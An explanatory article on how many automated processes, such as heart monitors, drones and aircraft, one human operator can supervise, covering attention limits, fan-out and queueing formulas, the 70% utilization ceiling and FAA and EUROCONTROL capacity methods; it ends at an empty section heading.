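# How many automated processes one person can supervise, and when two people must agree

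## What is asked of one person who supervises many automated processes?

In supervisory control, a machine runs a process while a person sets its goals, watches it and takes over when it goes wrong. Control towers, power stations, hospitals and drone units all depend on it, and many of them put one person in charge of several processes at once. Because human attention is limited, one kind of safety rule for this work limits how much a person may supervise at a time, and another forbids certain actions unless a second person confirms them.

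A hospital's heart-monitoring station is a typical example. Patients outside intensive care wear small transmitters that send their heart rhythm to a bank of screens, often in another part of the building, and software raises an alert when a rhythm looks wrong. Palchaudhuri, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Telemetry monitor watchers reduce bedside nurses' exposure to alarms*, counted every alert at one hospital over two months. On an average day, two watchers monitored 66 patients and received about 14 alerts an hour. Between five and six of these concerned a heart rate outside the set range, about four a battery, a loose lead or a similar problem, and nearly five a suspected lethal rhythm, such as a stopped heart. The watchers dismissed 87% of all alerts as false or unimportant and passed the rest, roughly two an hour, to a nurse. None of the suspected lethal alerts led to a call for the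 resuscitation team during the two months.

The watcher here is the operator, the person who supervises, whatever their job title. Each patient is a case. The operator's concurrent load is the number of cases they handle at once and the attention those cases demand. This arrangement is management by exception, in which the automation runs on its own and the operator steps in only when it flags something or something looks wrong. In the main alternative, management by consent, the automation proposes a step and waits for approval. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier drone experiment in which operators performed better under consent than under exception. But the paper adds that the number of vehicles per operator rose sharply only with management by exception, which helps to explain why it appeals to employers.

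Noticing the exception is only the start of the job. *What Happened on Telemetry?* (Sandau and Funk, 2019) discusses the death of a 78-year-old woman whose monitor was in another part of the hospital. The technician saw her heart slowing and phoned the ward, but her nurse was busy with another patient. While he waited on hold, he watched her heart slow further and then stop. He called again and nobody answered. He wondered whether staff were already with her, or whether her heart had not really stopped. He had detected the problem several minutes before the nurse found her, but this did not save her.

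### What one person can keep in mind

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can keep active while using it. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) builds on research that puts the limit of working memory at about three or four items, or familiar groups of items. Its experiments tested how much grouping helps. Participants memorized up to twelve items in four sets, for example three colors, then three shapes. When pauses separated the sets, people gained nearly three items from the later sets for every item they lost from the first. Without pauses, they gained only about one and a half, and when the sets were scrambled, the advantage disappeared. Calls and alarms in a control room tend to arrive scrambled, so grouping probably helps operators less than one would expect from looking at a tidy screen.

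Larger loads also change the kind of mistake people make. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, showed students between two and eight words in a row of frames and then asked which word had stood in a particular frame. Students made more errors on longer lists, usually by choosing a word from another frame and rarely by choosing one they had not just seen. In a control room, an operator might similarly remember the right altitude but attach it to the wrong aircraft, though this is an inference from word lists. These results do not mean that one person can supervise only four cases, because screens and written notes hold most of the details and the limit applies to whatever the operator is working on at that moment.

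Attention has a tighter limit. When two tasks overlap, people can generally perceive and move for both at once, but they choose a response for only one at a time, so the second has to wait. Otermans, Parton and Szameitat (2021), in *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, tested whether coordinating the two tasks also burdens working memory. Thirty people memorized five to seven letters, did either a single quick task or two overlapping ones, then recalled the letters. They recalled fewer after the overlapping tasks. The researchers favor the explanation that ordering tasks, holding one back and resuming it use the same mental resource that keeps memories fresh. Psychologists still disagree about whether people choose one response at a time because the brain can't do otherwise or because it helps them avoid mix-ups. Either way, an operator with two urgent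 cases has to delay one, and holding it back takes effort.

Switching between tasks makes the next response slower and often less accurate. Preparation typically removes only part of this effect (Brüning, 2025, *Preview position versus length*), and people differ in how well they prepare. When shown the next task in advance, some people start on it while finishing the current one, and earlier work suggests that these people tend to have larger working memories. A single limit for all operators will therefore be too high for some and too low for others.

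Interruptions do little harm in simple laboratory work. Participants in *Opportune moments for task interruptions* (2025) needed about half a second extra to resume. But their task stood still while they were away, whereas an aircraft keeps moving and a patient's condition can change. In *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021), 110 people tracked five of twelve dots drifting across a screen. The screen then switched to arithmetic for 5, 15 or 30 seconds while the dots kept moving out of sight. After 30 seconds, people identified 2.53 of the five targets on average, compared with the 2.08 expected from guessing. A real operator would lose track of less, because aircraft on a radar display carry labels, while the dots looked identical by then. But what the operator had planned for each aircraft is usually harder to read off a label. After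 the longer interruptions, people who were good at visual search resumed faster, which suggests that they rebuilt the scene by looking at it again. An operator with many cases has to do this repeatedly, which takes time.

### Situation awareness

Researchers call the picture that the operator keeps rebuilding "situation awareness". Mica Endsley's 1988 definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review across many fields, still treats this model as the foundation of the subject.

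A recent accident shows how the third level can fail even when the first does not. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gave Congress the agency's analysis. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with 7 to 12 aircraft at a time during the 20 minutes before the collision. He knew about both aircraft and had told the helicopter crew about the jet. They had answered that they could see it and would keep clear. This arrangement had worked many times before, so he expected it to work again and turned to other traffic. About 20 seconds before the collision, he checked with the crew once more, got the same answer, and moved on to another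 airplane.

The Board concluded that doing two jobs had increased the controller's workload and reduced his situation awareness. It also examined the design of the helicopter routes, the limits of the aircraft's alerting systems and failures of safety management, so the controller's workload was one problem among several.

### Watching for rare events

*Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (2017) repeats the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's point that automation leaves people two kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. People are not very good at monitoring. When they watch for rare signals over a long period, they miss more of them as time passes, an effect known as vigilance decline. Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1940s, found that it began within about half an hour. Trying harder does not prevent it, because sustained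 attention is tiring. Sandau and Funk warn of the "mesmerizing effect" of many screens at once in hospitals.

Supervising reliable machines is also difficult because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it, even when it contradicts one's own judgment. *Human control of AI systems* (2024) describes how operators trust a system more the longer it performs well, until they set aside their own assessments. The same bias can lead operators to assume that nothing is wrong when the software has flagged nothing.

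Unreliable alarms produce the opposite error. Staff who hear too many false ones stop reacting, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Cleveland Clinic's *Raising the Alarm on Rising CMU Notifications* (2025) reports that a central monitoring unit received an average of 79,080 notifications a month in 2020, or more than 100 an hour. Failing to react is understandable. At the hospital that Palchaudhuri and colleagues studied, a watcher who ignored every suspected lethal alert for two months would not have missed a single resuscitation. The technician who wondered whether his patient's heart had really stopped was drawing on similar experience. Checking every alert thoroughly would avoid both errors, but it would use up attention that is already short.

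### Why the number of cases is a poor measure of load

The clearest evidence that counting processes alone is misleading comes from a simulator study in which Porat and colleagues repeatedly tested five experienced military drone operators. At first, each operator monitored the health of five drones by comparing numbers on a screen with a paper checklist, one drone at a time. A full check of one drone took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. Within an hour the operators were complaining of exhaustion, and they could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

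The researchers then showed all the drones on one screen and marked any value outside its normal range. The check now took two minutes, and operators spotted most faults early, in about five seconds. The results were the same with ten drones as with five. However, operators were no quicker to trace a fault to its source or to notice a drone leaving its route. The sample was tiny, and the same people took part each time, so practice may have helped. But practice alone seems unlikely to explain how operators who could not manage five drones before could now manage ten.

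The work each case requires of the operator matters at least as much. In the same series of studies, one person could supervise the health of up to 15 drones but direct the missions and cameras of no more than three. Estimates of fan-out, the number of similar machines one operator can handle effectively, therefore mean little without a description of the task.

Timing matters as well as average workload, because several cases can need help at once. Suppose that each case needs the operator 2% of the time, independently of the others. With ten cases, two or more will need help at the same moment about 1.6% of the time. With three times as many cases, the figure rises more than sevenfold, to about 12%. Real cases are often not independent. A storm can delay every aircraft in a sector, and a network fault can blank every monitor on a ward, so the true risk may be much higher than this calculation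 suggests.

### How researchers measure workload

The simplest measure is time on task, which is how long an observer records the operator talking, typing or handling controls. Utilization is that time as a share of working time. Both leave out most of the watching and thinking. In the two minutes before the Washington collision, an observer could have timed the 29 transmissions between the controller and the aircraft on his frequency. The controller exchanged no words with six of the twelve aircraft he was responsible for, but he still had to keep track of them.

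Adding a secondary task comes closer to measuring mental effort. The tester takes any drop in performance on it as a sign of how much the main task demands. The letter-recall experiment by Otermans and colleagues uses this logic. People can protect one task by neglecting the other, so the researchers gave constant feedback on the processing tasks and told participants to be more careful if their accuracy fell below 80%. In a working control room, an artificial secondary task would also add to the load and might be unsafe. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) used a more natural version, staging simulated heart-rhythm emergencies on hospital monitors and timing the response. Nurses responded more slowly as their perceived workload rose, and experience made no difference, although the researchers caution that they could not fully separate these effects from other influences.

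Rating scales rely on people to report their own workload. The best known, NASA-TLX, has people score a task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. It is cheap and captures strain that timing the task would miss. But people usually fill it in afterward, when they may not remember two dangerous minutes as different from the rest of an ordinary hour, and someone who has lost track of a case may not know it. The Washington controller told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had about ten aircraft, and that the traffic then became manageable. He said he would have asked for help if two more helicopters had come. Homendy considers it likely that he felt overwhelmed again in the last two minutes, as traffic rose to twelve. By then he had little time to ask for help.

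### Load limits and two-person rules

A load limit caps how much work one operator may handle at once. It can be a staffing ratio, such as a maximum number of patients per watcher, or a traffic level at which a supervisor must divide one job between two people. It is meant to protect the operator's attention. With fewer cases, two are less likely to need help at the same time, and the operator has more time to catch up on each. A good limit also takes the decision to reduce the load away from the busy operator, who is least able to make it. The Washington tower had enough staff that night to separate the helicopter and airplane positions, but its procedures and training documents gave controllers no specific guidance on how or when to ask for relief.

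A two-person rule protects a particular action from one person's mistake or ill intent by requiring two authorized people to take part in it or confirm it, for example by turning two keys or separately checking a drug dose. The rule can stop a tired operator's slip. It can also stop a saboteur, which a load limit cannot do. It does much less to prevent omissions. The woman on the heart monitor died after a call went unanswered, and there was no wrong action for a second person to refuse. A colleague watching the same cases might catch such an omission, but only if they have attention to spare. In Washington, an assistant controller was responsible for warning about traffic conflicts, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the conflict alert sounded.

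## How is the number one person can supervise worked out?

For machines that mostly run by themselves, the standard calculation uses how long a machine can go without attention and how long the operator then needs to put it right. The result is called the operator's fan-out. It is an ideal figure, and much of the later research examines how far real operators fall short of it.

### The fan-out equation

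Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explain the idea with an imaginary robot crossing ground scattered with rocks and trees. The robot follows a compass heading and stops when it meets an obstacle. It makes good progress just after an instruction, but the longer the operator ignores it, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its expected progress declines. The designer picks the lowest acceptable level of performance, and neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can ignore the robot before its performance drops below that level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator must attend to the robot to bring its performance back up.

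Each machine goes through a cycle of running alone and receiving attention, which lasts NT + IT. During each cycle it occupies the operator for IT, so it takes up a share of the operator's time equal to IT ÷ (NT + IT). The number of machines that fit into the operator's time is 1 divided by that share:

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a machine runs for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention. It takes up a tenth of the operator's time in each 10-minute cycle, so the operator can handle ten such machines. The "+ 1" is the machine receiving attention at any moment while the other nine run.

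Designers can raise the number to 19 machines by either doubling the neglect time to 18 minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds. But a longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next tree, but doesn't get it to the target any sooner. A robot that accepts elaborate instructions may run alone for a long time, but the instructions can take so long to write that the operator ends up worse off.

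The equation also needs generous assumptions. All the machines must have the same neglect and interaction times, and one machine's needs must not affect another's. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) adds that requests for help must come one at a time and get an immediate response, and that the operator must never sit idle while a machine needs attention and must always choose the right machine. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the equation also ignores false alarms. In the example, the ten machines would have to need help in strict rotation, one each minute, for the whole shift, and the operator would be busy 100% of the time.

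### Measuring the two times

Neglect time depends partly on the person supervising the machine. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first measured it by dropping simulated robots at random places and timing how long they kept making progress. These times were much longer than the times people left the robots alone in practice. Operators saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. They also assigned shorter trips than the robots could have managed, because they did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles.

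Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided this by interaction time to get fan-out. The two versions give the same result if a machine keeps working while the operator attends to it, as a car does while someone steers. In the example, activity time would then be 10 minutes and fan-out would be 10. If the machine stops during its minute of attention, activity time is 9 minutes and fan-out is 9, which is the number of machines working at any moment.

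To test the equation, the researchers had groups of eight people race to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available and prizes for the fastest. Earlier participants, who had no prizes to win, often took their payment without trying hard, and their fan-out was low. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when the robots could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around whatever they sensed nearby. With the same robots and controls, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1 in mazes with an obstacle density of 22% instead of 35%. A staffing ratio worked out under easy conditions could therefore be far too high for difficult ones.

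Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly, since most of it is thinking. They calculated it from the other two quantities and checked whether it was the same for all three kinds of robot, as it should be if it depends only on the screen and controls. It was in the first two races, though so few people took part that the evidence is limited. But when they slowed the bouncing robots so that people could run more of them, the calculated effort per interaction rose by about 40% as fan-out went from 1.6 to 4.4. They attributed the rise to operators taking longer to check more robots and having to recall a different situation at each switch.

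Planners who time an operator with one or two machines and put the result into the equation will overestimate how many the operator can handle, because each interaction takes longer when there are more machines. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that catching up on each robot's situation is the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. In a dot-tracking experiment by Labonté and Vachon, people lost nearly all their targets during a 30-second interruption, which may help explain why.

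### Adding the time that machines spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the equation to account for wait time, which they divide by cause. Interaction wait is the time a machine waits while the operator works out what is wrong with it and enters a solution. Queue wait occurs while the operator is busy with another machine. Wait from lost situation awareness occurs when a machine needs help and the operator has not realized it. A drone with a failed sensor might go unnoticed for three minutes, wait another minute while the operator finishes rerouting a second drone, and then wait a minute and a half for a diagnosis and a new plan.

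Interaction wait is already part of interaction time, so the corrected equation adds only the other two, with WT as their sum:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

In the earlier example, suppose that in each cycle a machine waits half a minute in the queue and goes unnoticed for a minute and a half. WT is then 2 minutes, and fan-out falls from 10 machines to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4.

The correction counts waiting as work, even though a machine that waits unnoticed takes up none of the operator's time. This still makes sense, because an operator is not handling a machine effectively while its performance is below the acceptable level. But it makes the result a cautious limit rather than a forecast, and Cummings and Mitchell present it only as an upper bound.

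To measure the waits, they gave 12 people a simulated mission with four drones attacking air defenses. Most participants had military or pilot training, though none had operated drones in service. The drones flew themselves along planned routes. The operators watched their progress, changed the plans when the situation changed, and usually gave the commands to arm and fire.

Each person used one of four interfaces, so each interface had only three users. The plainest showed the schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a timeline. A third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and suggestions for avoiding them. The most automated used management by exception, meaning that the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13.

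Interaction waits averaged 82 seconds, queue waits 35 seconds, and waits due to lost situation awareness 264 seconds. Waits due to lost situation awareness made up 63% of all waiting in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busier session into their equation, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the interface. The smallest fall was with management by exception, where operators didn't have to give routine commands but still sometimes failed to notice that a drone needed a new plan.

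Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that people who used the interface with warnings and suggestions became fixated on perfecting the whole schedule. They lost track of what the drones were doing while trying to fix bottlenecks that had not happened yet. In the busier session, they were no longer controlling even four drones effectively. The paper also reports signs of automation bias among people who used management by exception.

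The percentages are uncertain. The 36% comes from three people. Everyone supervised exactly four drones, so the fall is in calculated capacity, not in the number of drones that people managed. The researchers also inferred that an operator had lost awareness whenever a drone needed help and the operator was not engaged in any task. This would include an operator who had noticed the problem and was thinking about it. Even so, the gap between 264 seconds and 35 is large enough that unnoticed problems probably did cause more delay than queues. Hiring more operators or speeding up their controls would shorten the queues, but operators would still have to notice problems.

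### Why a limit must sit well below full use

Nehme and Cummings describe a queueing model in which the operator is like the only cashier in a shop and the vehicles that need help are the customers. In the simplest version, requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and handling times vary at random around an average of s minutes. Utilization, ρ, is the fraction of time the operator is busy, and it equals λ × s. If a request arrives every two minutes on average and takes one minute to handle, the operator is busy half the time.

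Let W be the mean wait before the operator turns to a request. Each request stays for W + s in total, so the average number present at any moment is the arrival rate times the length of the stay, or λ(W + s). Because arrivals are random, a new request finds that many ahead of it on average. Each of these needs s more minutes on average. (This is true even of the one in progress, because the model assumes that the time already spent on a task gives no clue to the time left.) The mean wait is therefore

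W = s × λ(W + s) = ρ(W + s)

and solving for W gives

W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × s

At 50% utilization, the mean wait equals one handling time. It rises to 2.3 handling times at 70%, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%. At 100%, the queue grows without limit because the operator has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

The fan-out equation puts the operator at exactly this point because it fills all of the operator's time. With a fixed group of machines, delays are less severe than the formula predicts, because a machine that is already waiting does not send more requests. The table applies the same kind of randomness to machines that run for an average of 9 minutes, then need an average of 1 minute of help and stop until they get it.

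| Machines | Operator busy | Mean wait for help | Machines running, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 21 seconds | 3.5 |
| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 5.0 |
| 8 | 71% | 75 seconds | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 7.5 |

Going from six machines to ten adds only two and a half working machines and nearly triples the wait. The figures in the table hold only if the operator notices every request at once and never takes a break, so real waits would be longer.

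The table also shows that the corrected fan-out equation is hard to apply, because wait time depends on the number of machines. With ten machines, the queue wait is two minutes and the equation gives a capacity of four. With four machines, the wait is only 21 seconds and the equation gives between seven and eight. The calculated capacity matches the actual number of machines at about six. Measuring waits with one number of machines and using them to choose a different number will therefore give a misleading result.

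The mean wait also depends on how much handling times vary. If every request took the same time, the mean wait would be half that given by the simple formula. If most requests are trivial and a few take very long, the mean wait can be much longer than the formula gives. An operator can shorten the wait for urgent cases by taking them first, but the other cases then wait longer.

Bursts of requests lengthen waits even more. Suppose that four requests arrive together every 20 minutes and each takes a minute. The operator is busy only 20% of the time, but the four requests wait zero, one, two and three minutes, an average of 1.5. If the same number of requests arrived at random, the average wait would be a quarter of a minute. If ten requests arrived together, the last would wait nine minutes, even if the operator had been idle beforehand. Average utilization is therefore a poor basis for a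 limit where one event can disable many machines together.

### Is there a general ceiling of 70%?

Writers on supervisory control often treat 70% utilization as a ceiling, and airspace planners use a similar threshold. Cummings and Mitchell write that people who work above 70% perform significantly worse. They cite Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 paper on supervising autonomous vehicles, Rouse's 1983 book on models of human-machine interaction, and Schmidt's 1978 analysis of air traffic controllers' workload.

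Schmidt used simulations to estimate how long controllers' tasks took, then applied a queueing model in which delays grew rapidly between about 65% and 75% utilization. Part of the support for the ceiling is therefore a calculated curve like the one derived above. Cummings and Guerlain add evidence from experiments in which performance declined at similar levels. It seems safe to conclude that operators under time pressure start to struggle somewhere in this range.

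The evidence for 70% as a universal limit is much weaker. In the simple queueing model, the mean wait rises smoothly through that point, from 1.9 handling times at 65% to 2.3 at 70% and 3 at 75%. The right limit depends on how long a case can safely wait. By the same formula, an operator who must keep the mean wait to w handling times can be busy for at most w ÷ (1 + w) of the time. The limit is 75% if a case can wait for three handling times, but 20% if it can wait for only a quarter of one. Even 20% may be too high for a dangerous process, because the formula limits only the average wait and some cases will wait far longer.

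Utilization leaves out most watching and thinking, so spending 70% of an hour on radio calls is a different load from spending 70% of it clicking through drone schedules. Two workplaces that count tasks differently will also get different percentages for the same work. Utilization is therefore most useful as a warning sign within one workplace that always measures it the same way.

### How operators divide their attention

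The calculations so far assume that the operator picks the right machine to help next. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this assumption. They argue that a useful account of a team of one operator and several robots must measure how well the operator's interactions with a robot go, how well the robot does when ignored, and how efficiently the operator divides attention. Measures of divided attention include how long the operator takes to decide which robot to help, how long robots wait because a problem goes unnoticed, and how often the operator picks the best robot. To estimate the last of these, they simulated how the mission would go under different choices.

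Twelve people, mostly students, each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. They had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze before it "blew up". The operator chose the robots' destinations, and the robots found their own way there. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something on camera. Operators gained a point for each object collected and lost a point for each robot left in the maze at the end.

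The number of objects rose with team size up to six robots and then leveled off. Teams of six and eight also lost more robots than teams of two and four, so the best scores came with four to six. As teams grew, operators less often chose the right robot to help. The fan-out equation has no term for this error, which can occur even when an operator is fully occupied and responds at once.

Crandall and Cummings then checked whether existing methods could have predicted the best team size. They calculated fan-out separately from measurements taken at each team size. The basic equation, NT/IT + 1, gave a larger answer the more robots people had, and the answer was in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight. This happened because people with only two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting routes, which shortened neglect time, while people with eight left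 each robot alone for longer. The version with wait times gave steadier answers, but they were too low. Of the two other methods, one depended heavily on the number of robots, and the other gave a fan-out of three from most team sizes and five from teams of six. None of the four was reliable enough to replace a test with real operators at the intended team size.

A larger experiment with the same simulator gave similar results. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme tested 64 people with two to eight vehicles. People collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but not with eight. They also lost more vehicles when they had four than when they had two, and more again when they had six. Some participants had software that suggested cities on the map, some had vehicles that chose their own destinations unless the operator objected,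 and some had both. The two aids together increased the number of objects collected, but the researchers found no significant effect on the number of vehicles lost.

For a safety limit, the number of vehicles lost may matter more than the score. Both experiments counted one lost vehicle as equal to one collected object, and the researchers note that the best team size depends on this weighting. People lost the fewest vehicles when they had only two, so smaller teams would have looked better if a lost vehicle had counted as ten objects. An employer who measures output and a regulator who counts accidents could reasonably choose different limits from the same data.

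Operators are also poor judges of their own limit. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008), an earlier report with the same title, examined participants who had worked without either aid. With eight vehicles available, the average user sent more than six into the maze within the first minute. Users could have left the surplus vehicles outside without penalty, but many kept sending vehicles in too late, then spent the last minute rushing to get them out. Like the Washington controller, they had trouble judging when to reduce the load, which is another reason to set the limit in advance.

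Having a computer recommend or choose the next vehicle did not improve scores when Crandall and Cummings tested it with 12 more people and eight vehicles. In one version, the computer highlighted the vehicles it recommended, and people chose one of them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% when they could not see the recommendations. In the other, the computer normally made the choice. Each interaction then took about 1.6 seconds longer than in the earlier experiment, apparently because people still had to work out the situation of a vehicle they had not picked themselves. The test was small, and the computer's strategy was based on data from a slightly different setup, so a better strategy might have helped.

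### Can an operator have too few machines?

A light workload also causes problems. In eight-minute missions, people with spare time interfered with robots that could have been left alone. Those missions were too short to show much decline in vigilance.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a driving study, found the same tendency. In the study, 24 people monitored between three and nine simulated automated cars in a setting modeled on the English city of Coventry. They only watched, and when a car seemed to need help, they passed it to a separate remote driver. Earlier experiments had mixed watching with fixing, which may help to explain why estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12.

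Situation awareness was highest with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. With only three, people tended to micromanage, and they often handed over control because they wrongly judged that a human driver was needed. In a real fleet, each needless handover would take up a remote driver's time and could delay help for a car that needs it. A minimum load may therefore be worth considering as well as a maximum, at least when the job is only monitoring.

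Two accounts of the study disagree about whether one person can monitor nine cars. The paper's abstract reports that people could cope with temporary surges to nine without a significant drop in performance. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), a press release about the study, describes a considerable drop at nine and puts the safe number at up to five. Both could be true if average performance fell but the study's 24 participants were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. The lack of a significant drop in such a small group would not show that nine cars are safe. Both accounts agree that performance held steady from five to seven cars. That range applies to people who only watched the cars and took 13 seconds on average to respond. An operator who also had to solve each car's problem would be unavailable to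 the other cars while doing so.

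## How many aircraft can one air traffic controller handle?

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into blocks called sectors, assign each one to a controller or a small team, and work out separately how many aircraft each sector can handle at a time. In the table that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used until early 2019, the values ranged from 5 aircraft to 18. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar point out in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)* that a sector typically has enough room to keep its traffic safely apart, and that the limit is how many aircraft the controllers can manage.

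### Thirty-six seconds per aircraft

The FAA calls its figure the Monitor Alert Parameter. The old formula, which dated from 1995, assumed that a controller had to give each aircraft 36 seconds of attention, or 0.6 of a minute, on its way through the sector:

value = average minutes in the sector ÷ 0.6

A sector that aircraft crossed in 6 minutes therefore had a baseline value of 10, and one that they crossed in 3 minutes had a value of 5. The FAA capped the baseline at 18. Local staff could raise or lower it by up to 3, or by more through a separate process.

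This is the fan-out equation in another form, with the crossing time as the full cycle and the 36 seconds as the interaction time. It has the same weakness, because a sector that takes six minutes to cross and always holds ten aircraft keeps the controller busy 100% of the time. Ten might work as a warning level for a short peak, but it would be a poor target for a whole shift.

Hanson and colleagues accept the logic of the formula but object to using 36 seconds everywhere. The FAA could easily measure how long aircraft spent in each sector, but it had no comparable data on how long controllers spent on each aircraft, so it used one figure for the whole country. For example, an aircraft might need 54 seconds of a controller's time in a sector where two streams of traffic merge, and 24 seconds in one where everything flies level in the same direction. If both sectors take six minutes to cross,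 the formula gives ten aircraft for each, although the first can hold only six or seven and the second can hold 15.

Even the crossing time was hard to measure. FAA policy was to average it over one working week, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. Hanson and colleagues checked this against about 779,000 flights through 42 sectors around Miami in 2015. In one sector, the 12-hour average was 9.9 minutes, but the average for a single hour could differ from it by 4.1 minutes, enough to change the sector's value by about seven aircraft. Leaving out flights that clipped the edge of a sector and stayed less than a minute raised the value by one aircraft on average and by more than three in the most affected sector.

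Traffic managers also told the researchers that policy required staff to lower the value when conditions such as storms made the work harder, but staff often did not enter the change in the system. The managers said staff also had no guidance on what value to use after splitting a sector or combining two.

### A trigger for review

The FAA and the MITRE Corporation, a research organization, built a model of controllers' workload to replace the formula. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) introduced the model as interim guidance in November 2018, and the change entered the permanent order in February 2019. The FAA's reasons for the change largely match the researchers' criticisms. The formula ignored differences in workload and complexity between sectors, did not directly account for how these changed over time, and covered only single sectors, although controllers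 often work two or more sectors as one.

The FAA's current order, *Monitor Alert Parameter*, defines the figure as a "numerical trigger value". Software forecasts the traffic in each sector, and traffic managers must set it to look at least one hour ahead, preferably one and a half to two and a half. In the version Hanson and colleagues describe, a period turns yellow when the forecast approaches the value and red when it exceeds it. After a red alert, traffic managers must analyze the period, notify the staff responsible for the sector and recommend what to do. After a yellow alert, they notify those staff only if abnormal conditions seem likely to degrade the service. They log each red alert and any action taken, and keep the record for 45 days. If the same sector sets off alerts at the same time every day, the FAA may redraw the sector or spread the traffic.

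The order does not forbid an eleventh aircraft in a sector with a value of ten. According to Hanson and colleagues, staff who receive an alert often accept the extra traffic for a short time, split the sector or assign another controller to it. If that is not enough, they can space aircraft farther apart, reroute them or hold flights on the ground. Staff can also raise or lower the value.

This flexibility makes sense because a count doesn't show whether aircraft are easy or difficult to handle, and an absolute limit of ten would leave the eleventh circling or push it into a neighboring sector that might be just as busy. But it also means the controller's protection depends on how well other people judge the alert.

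### Forty-two minutes of work in an hour

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across much of Europe, estimates a sector's capacity from controllers' working time, using a simulation method called CAPAN. Russo explains in *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* that the program runs a sample of traffic through a model of the airspace, and that each event in a flight triggers tasks of a set length. When an airliner enters a sector, the controller takes its first call, updates its flight information and searches for conflicts with other aircraft. If it has to descend, the controller also gives the clearance and checks the new level. The program adds up these tasks for each controller, and the sector reaches its theoretical capacity when the total comes to 42 minutes in an hour, or 70%.

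The other 18 minutes allow for recovery and for work that the program cannot count, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. They also provide the spare time that keeps queues short.

EUROCONTROL arrived at the 70% threshold by calibration. During the first CAPAN studies, it ran real-time simulations, in which controllers handle simulated traffic live, and used them to fine-tune the program's rules for events and tasks. Flynn, Benkouar and Christien (2003) report in *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* that real-time simulations and an operational trial validated the threshold. The number therefore depends on CAPAN's own list of tasks and times. If EUROCONTROL had assumed that every task took 10% longer, traffic that scored 70% would have scored 77%, with no change in what controllers could manage. The fact that research on drones and other machines also found a 70% ceiling is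 therefore weaker support for a general limit than it looks.

Applying CAPAN's threshold of 42 minutes of work an hour to the old US formula shows roughly how little slack the formula left. At 36 seconds of work per flight, a controller reaches the threshold with 70 flights an hour. If each flight stays for six minutes, an average of seven are in the sector at once, compared with the formula's ten. The comparison is approximate, since the FAA may have meant its 36 seconds to include some of the monitoring that CAPAN leaves out.

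Planners then convert the 42 minutes into a number of flights, and the result depends on the method. They can take the hour with the most work and add or remove flights until the controller's total reaches 42 minutes. Or they can plot workload against flights for every simulated hour, fit a curve, and find the number of flights at which it reaches 70%. Flynn and colleagues compared the two methods for 14 sectors controlled from Maastricht, in the Netherlands. In one sector, both gave 45 flights an hour, which was also the center's declared limit. In another, the busiest-hour method gave 36 and the curve gave 49.

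The gap arises because the same number of flights can produce very different amounts of work. The curve gives simple and complex hours equal weight, and in most sectors the busiest hour is also the most complex. Flynn and colleagues argue that controllers must plan for the harder case because they are responsible for safety. The researchers removed every point below the curve, leaving only hours with more work than usual for their traffic, and fitted a new curve. In the sector with the large gap, this lowered the estimate from 49 to 42.

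### Sustained traffic and short peaks

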